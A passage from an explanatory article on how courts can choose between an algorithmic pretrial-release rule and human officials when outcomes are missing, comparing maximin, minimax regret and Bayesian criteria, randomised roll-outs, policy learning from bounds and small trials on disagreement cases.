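Maximin is even more cautious when it is applied before anyone sees the data. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that it then keeps the status quo whatever the data show. A court might plan to adopt the rule if the log looks favourable enough. But if the rule is harmful, the log will sometimes look favourable by chance, so the plan's worst case is worse than that of never adopting the rule. The table avoids this result only because it treats the ranges as known exactly.

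**Minimax regret** compares each option with the best one available. The court could lose up to 4 points of benefit by keeping the officials if the rule is better, and up to 6 points by adopting the rule if the officials are better. A court that must use one or the other for every case should therefore keep the officials. Under minimax regret, unlike maximin, a court may adopt a rule that might do harm. If the rule released only 50 of the extra 100 people, its benefit would be between −1 and +4 points, and the court would adopt it, although that rule would also detain 50 more people than the officials do.

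One drawback is that the choice between two options can depend on a third. Suppose a vendor offers a second rule with a benefit between −20 and +7 points, which is highest when the first rule's benefit is also highest. Keeping the officials could now fall 7 points short of the best option, while adopting the first rule could still fall at most 6 points short. The court would switch to the first rule because the second was available, even though it would never choose the second.

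**Bayesian averaging** assigns a probability to every possible truth and chooses the option with the best average result. If every number of would-be offenders from 0 to 100 is equally likely, the average is 50 and the rule's expected benefit is −1 point, so the court keeps the officials. This method can use what people know about the hearings, and it gives an absurd worst case less weight than a likely one.

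The probabilities are hard to choose. Suppose a prosecutor expects 60 of the 100 to offend and a defence lawyer expects 15. If the court gives their views equal weight, it expects 37.5 and adopts the rule. If it gives the prosecutor's view 60% of the weight, it expects 42 and keeps the officials. The court can't determine from the log which weight is right. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, object that researchers commonly have little credible basis for choosing such probabilities.

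Minimax regret also requires judgment, because it depends on the ends of the range. Few people believe that all 100 would offend. If the court could defend the assumption that at most 60 would, the range without an instrument would become −2 to +4 points, and even the all-or-nothing version would choose the rule. A court should therefore decide which assumptions it believes before it applies any criterion. Even then, as Manski acknowledges, its choice can be reasonable, but nobody can show that it is optimal.

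### Giving the rule a share of the cases

Suppose the court gives a randomly chosen fraction p of cases to the rule and the rest to the officials. Let L and U be the lowest and highest possible benefit of using the rule in every case instead of the officials, with L below zero and U above it. If the true benefit is U, the court loses (1 − p)U by not using the rule everywhere. If the true benefit is L, the court loses p(−L) by using the rule at all.

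Raising p makes the first loss smaller and the second larger, so the larger of the two is as small as possible when they are equal:

(1 − p)U = p(−L), which gives p = U / (U − L)

Without an instrument, the recommended share p is 4/10, or 40%, and the most the court could lose is 2.4 points, compared with 4 points if it kept the officials for everyone. The weak instrument raises p only slightly, to 3.4/8, or 42.5%, but lowers the largest possible loss to about 2 points.

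The same 40% applies no matter how much weight the court gives to needless detention. This is because the rule's net benefit is still proportional to 40 − m, and multiplying both ends of a range by the same number doesn't change p.

The rule and the officials agree on 800 of the 1,000 defendants, so a 40% roll-out would change the decision for only about 80 people, 40 newly released and 40 newly detained.

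Manski argues for dividing cases between the options because this diversifies the court's decisions across the population. The court is certain to make some mistakes, but it can't make the same mistake about everyone. Manski distinguishes this from a randomised choice such as tossing one coin to decide whether the whole court adopts the rule. The coin toss has the same expected loss, but it doesn't give this protection because every case ends up under the same option.

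Minimax regret generally divides cases between the options when outcomes are missing. *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) explains that the criterion assigns everyone the same option only when one option dominates. Montiel Olea and colleagues show that, with sampling error, there are infinitely many minimax-regret procedures if the range is wide enough. All of them sometimes divide cases, and two of them can give different recommendations from the same data. Montiel Olea and colleagues propose the one that divides cases least often, since many organisations find it hard to run two systems at once.

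How much to hedge also depends on how much the court wants to avoid large losses. In *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (2023), the decision-maker minimises average squared regret, so a loss of 4 points counts sixteen times as much as a loss of 1. The best procedure then always divides cases between the options, even when the identified set is narrow.

### Is it fair to use a lottery?

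The main ethical objection to a lottery is that it treats identical people differently. If two defendants with the same record appeared on the same day, one could go home while the other went to jail.

Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, accepts that this is a real drawback. Everyone has the same chance of each treatment beforehand, but people end up receiving different treatments. Democracies usually expect equality in the treatment people actually receive. On the usual reading, the US Constitution's Equal Protection clause requires the same laws for everyone in a jurisdiction, not just an equal chance of facing different laws.

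Choosing people at random is accepted in some cases, such as tax audits, jury service and the Vietnam draft lottery. Medical trials are the closest comparison. Doctors may randomise patients only in clinical equipoise, when nobody can say in advance which treatment is better. A range of possible gains from the new rule that includes zero describes that situation well. A trial is also informative because it gives different people different treatments.

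A court that assigns cases to officials at random already runs a lottery of this kind. In the strong version of the log, a low-risk defendant had a 3% chance of detention with one official and a 26% chance with the other. This difference weakens the claim that the present system treats similar defendants alike, though it does not justify adding a second lottery.

Using the rule in one courthouse and leaving decisions in another to its officials would be easier to administer than a lottery among individual cases, but it would place all the uncertainty about the rule on the people of one district. *The Moral Burden of Ambiguity Aversion* (2020) favors exposing two people to the same moderate uncertainty over exposing them to unequal amounts, because they then share the moral burden. On that view, the lottery is fairer.

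### How the criteria come apart

In the pretrial example, the officials' offence rate is known, so the court needs only the range for the difference. When both options are uncertain, as in *Individualized Decision-Making Under Partial Identification* (Cui, 2021), the decision-maker needs the range for each option as well as the range for the difference.

In the real bail data described earlier, between 10% and 41% of defendants would miss court if judges released everyone without bail, and between 3% and 72% if they set bail for everyone. A court that looked only at best cases would set bail for everyone. Under maximin, it would release everyone without bail, because 41% is better than 72%. All-or-nothing minimax regret leads to the same choice, because the court could lose at most 38 percentage points by waiving bail but up to 62 by setting it. If the court could divide cases, under minimax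 regret it would set bail for 38% of them.

Cui concludes that no rule is optimal under every criterion, and suggests asking people about their attitude to risk. This could work for a patient choosing a treatment, but it is less suitable for a bail court, where the defendant and the possible victim would answer differently.

Cui also gives an example in which tailoring decisions to each person leads to a worse result than treating everyone alike. Two equally large groups face a choice about treatment, and the treatment raises the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points in both. The analyst has a valid instrument but does not know the true effect. Working through Cui's model gives these ranges:

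| Group | Range for the effect (points) | All-or-nothing minimax regret | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | −29.3 to +30.7 | Treat | Yes |
| Second group | −30.2 to +29.8 | Do not treat | No |
| Both together | −29.8 to +30.2 | Treat | Yes |

An analyst who ignores the groups correctly treats everyone, while one who tailors the decision to them withholds a helpful treatment from half the population. *Treatment Choice in Heterogeneous Populations Using Experiments without Covariate Data* (2013) had already argued more generally that, under ambiguity, having more options can lower welfare. Recording more about people makes more rules available, and the decision-maker may pick a bad one.

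Despite this, organisations can still reasonably tailor decisions. The pooled analysis is right by luck, because its range is centred only 0.2 points above zero. The tailored rule still has the smaller maximum regret, 29.6 points compared with 29.8, so the criterion works as intended. The problem arises from turning a range that is almost symmetrical around zero into a definite yes or no. If the analyst divides cases between treatment and no treatment, both approaches treat about half of the population and the paradox nearly disappears.

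Cui recommends running a standard analysis first and then checking it against the bounds, which is a sensible way to find clear mistakes. In data on 3,010 young American men, with a nearby college as the instrument, Cui asked who would earn more by continuing their education beyond high school. The standard analysis recommended more education for 2,106 of them, and the bounds reversed the advice for only 53 of the 3,010. But where the bounds include zero, the advice still depends on the assumption that there are no unobserved confounders, and in Cui's paradox the standard analysis succeeds because that assumption happens to be true.

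### Learning a rule from the bounds

An organisation can also use the bounds to design an AI rule, rather than only to evaluate one fixed in advance. *Improved bounds and inference on optimal regimes* (Laurendeau, Sarvet and Stensrud, 2024) describes a method that Hongming Pu and Bo Zhang published in 2021. It gives each possible mistake a penalty equal to the largest loss it could cause. The penalty is the size of the lower bound on the treatment's effect for wrongly treating someone, and the size of the upper bound for wrongly not treating them. The method then searches for the rule with the smallest average penalty.

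For pretrial release, this leads to a simple test. Let an offence cost 1 and a needless detention cost ℓ, and suppose that between r_L and r_U of a certain kind of defendant would offend if released. Releasing them could turn out worse than detaining them by up to (1 + ℓ)r_U − ℓ, and detaining them could turn out worse by up to ℓ − (1 + ℓ)r_L. Releasing has the smaller penalty if:

(r_L + r_U) / 2 < ℓ / (1 + ℓ)

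*Orthogonal Policy Learning with Ordinal Outcomes* (2026) derives the same kind of test, based on the midpoint of the bounds, for outcomes with several ordered levels.

With the strong instrument, the range is 10.9% to 13.7% (midpoint 12.3%) for the low-risk group and 13.3% to 80% (midpoint 46.7%) for the high-risk group. If a needless detention is half as bad as an offence, the cut-off is 33%, so the method releases the low-risk group and detains the high-risk group, as the AI rule does. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the cut-off is 50%, and the method releases everyone.

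The second result should worry a court because the high-risk midpoint of 46.7% is based on assuming that exactly half of the 200 people with missing outcomes would offend, and nothing in the log supports that assumption. Rules learned from wide bounds depend heavily on such midpoints, so an organisation should check how much of a learned rule comes from recorded outcomes.

Hruza, Morzywołek and colleagues (2025), in *Partial Identification Learning with Categorical Treatments for Individualized Treatment Rules*, extend Pu and Zhang's method to more than two options, such as release, supervision and detention. The penalty for choosing an option is the highest upper bound among the other options minus the chosen option's lower bound. They prove that the gap between a rule's worst-case loss and its true loss is at most the total width of the bounds, averaged over people. A stronger instrument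 narrows the bounds, so the worst-case loss that the method minimises is closer to the true loss that the organisation cares about.

Other methods use maximin. The method in *Sharp sensitivity bounds and maximin policy learning under violations of principal ignorability* (2026) assigns each person the treatment with the higher lower bound, and can restrict its search to short decision trees that staff can read.

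An organisation using a worst-case method must also choose between the best guaranteed outcome and the best guaranteed improvement on a baseline. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, show that the two can lead to different rules. In the bail example, waiving bail for everyone has the better guaranteed outcome, with a rate of missed court dates of at most 41%. But if the baseline is bail for everyone, waiving it could raise that rate by 38 percentage points, so a court that wants a guaranteed improvement would keep bail.

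Jin and colleagues applied their method to Head Start, the US preschool programme. A standard method produced a rule that favoured healthier children from higher-income families. Their method, which allows for hidden factors, produced a rule that gave priority to children with lower family incomes and less educated mothers. The second rule fits the programme's mission, but nobody knows which rule would have helped children more.

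The rule can also use the human's decision as an input. Laurendeau and colleagues prove that the best rule using both the recorded data and the human's decision is at least as good as the best rule using the recorded data alone. If an offence is six times as bad as a needless detention, release is right for anyone with a risk below 14.3%. With the strong instrument, the low-risk group's overall risk is below that level, so a rule that doesn't use the officials' decisions should release the whole group. But between 16% and 36% of the low-risk people whom officials detained would offend if released, so a rule that uses those decisions should keep these people in detention.

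Such a rule doesn't save the officials any work, since they still have to decide every case first. They might also decide differently once they know a computer can overrule them.

### A trial on the disagreement cases

A range that includes zero is often a reason to collect a different kind of data. Bastani, Bastani and Chen (2026), in *A Hierarchy of Policy Learning Problems*, suggest also asking an easier question. Finding a rule that improves on a simple baseline takes less data than finding the best rule, and learning whether an improving rule exists may take even less. Knowing whether one exists can help an organisation decide whether to run a trial or give up on the idea. However, their results concern limited sample sizes, so the organisation still needs the missing outcomes.

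A trial that covers only those outcomes can be small. For each new defendant, the court records both the official's decision and the AI rule's decision before carrying out either.

1. If they agree, the court does what both recommend.
2. If only the official would release the defendant, the court releases them and records whether they offend. This shows whether the rule's detention would have prevented an offence.
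3. If only the AI rule would release the defendant, the court uses a lottery to decide whether to release them.

Only the third group needs a lottery, and it contains 100 of the 1,000 defendants in the invented log. The court wants to know whether fewer than 40% of them would offend. If the true figure is 26%, the middle of the strong instrument's range, about 100 releases would give the court a 90% chance of getting a 95% confidence interval entirely below 40%. This calculation treats the 40% benchmark as known, which is reasonable if the log is large, because the benchmark comes from recorded offences.

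If the court released half of this group at random, it would need to see about 2,000 defendants. A conventional trial that used the rule in half of all cases and compared overall offence rates would need about 18,000, because the rule changes nothing in most cases. Answering the same question with the strong instrument would have required a log of about 109,000.

If 26% of the released people offend, the trial will lead to about 26 offences that detention would have prevented, and about 74 people will avoid a needless detention. The court could start with a few releases and stop if too many people offend.

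Officials may also insist on a veto when, for example, someone has threatened a witness. If they veto 10 of every 100 releases in this group, those outcomes stay missing and the range for the rule's benefit is one percentage point wide rather than ten, apart from sampling error. The court could make the vetoes part of the policy it plans to adopt, and then it would not need those outcomes.

For money bail, both outcomes are unknown, so the court has to use a lottery whichever way the rule and the official disagree. The difference between the two policies is then:

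V(π) − V(π₀) = P(π(X) ≠ D) · (average outcome when the court follows the rule − average outcome when it follows the official)

Both averages cover only disagreement cases. In the invented log, the trial would involve 200 of every 1,000 defendants.

A partial roll-out can serve as this trial if the court chooses the cases by lottery and records both decisions. With the 40% share from minimax regret, the court would release about 40 of the 100 people whose outcomes are missing, and it could revise the share as results came in. If the law does not let an algorithm decide, the court can randomise who sees its advice, but that trial would measure how officials respond to the advice.

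### What no bound covers

All of these calculations depend on the outcome recorded in the log, here the pretrial offence rate, which doesn't include the other effects of detention. People who are detained can lose their jobs or homes, and some may become more likely to offend after the case ends. The AI rule detains as many people as the officials do, but not the same ones. If more of the people it detains have jobs or young children, the rule could do more harm than the officials do even while it reduces offending. A court could assign a harm to each detention, as above, but if it doesn't record these consequences it will have to guess how large that harm should be.

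Behaviour can also change once people know about the rule. If the rule relies on the current charge, prosecutors may choose charges with its recommendation in mind, and defence lawyers may bargain over them differently. One defendant's release could also affect another's behaviour, for example if two members of the same gang were both released. Manski notes that decision theory covers only "known unknowns", the possibilities that someone has thought to list.

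Finally, next year's defendants may differ from those in the log. Suppose the share of people whom only the rule would release rises from 10% to 15%, and nothing else changes. If between 16% and 36% of them would offend, as estimated with the strong instrument, the rule's benefit would be between −1.4 and +1.6 points, so an improvement would no longer be certain.

If only the mix of recorded characteristics has changed, the analyst can recalculate the bounds with the new proportions. This won't work if the hidden factors have changed, for example because a local shelter closed and more defendants have nowhere to live. Some methods protect against the worst change of a given size, but Jin and colleagues think they are often too cautious and hard to interpret.

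Where the law allows, a court that adopts the rule can watch for such changes by continuing to release a small random sample of the people the rule would detain.
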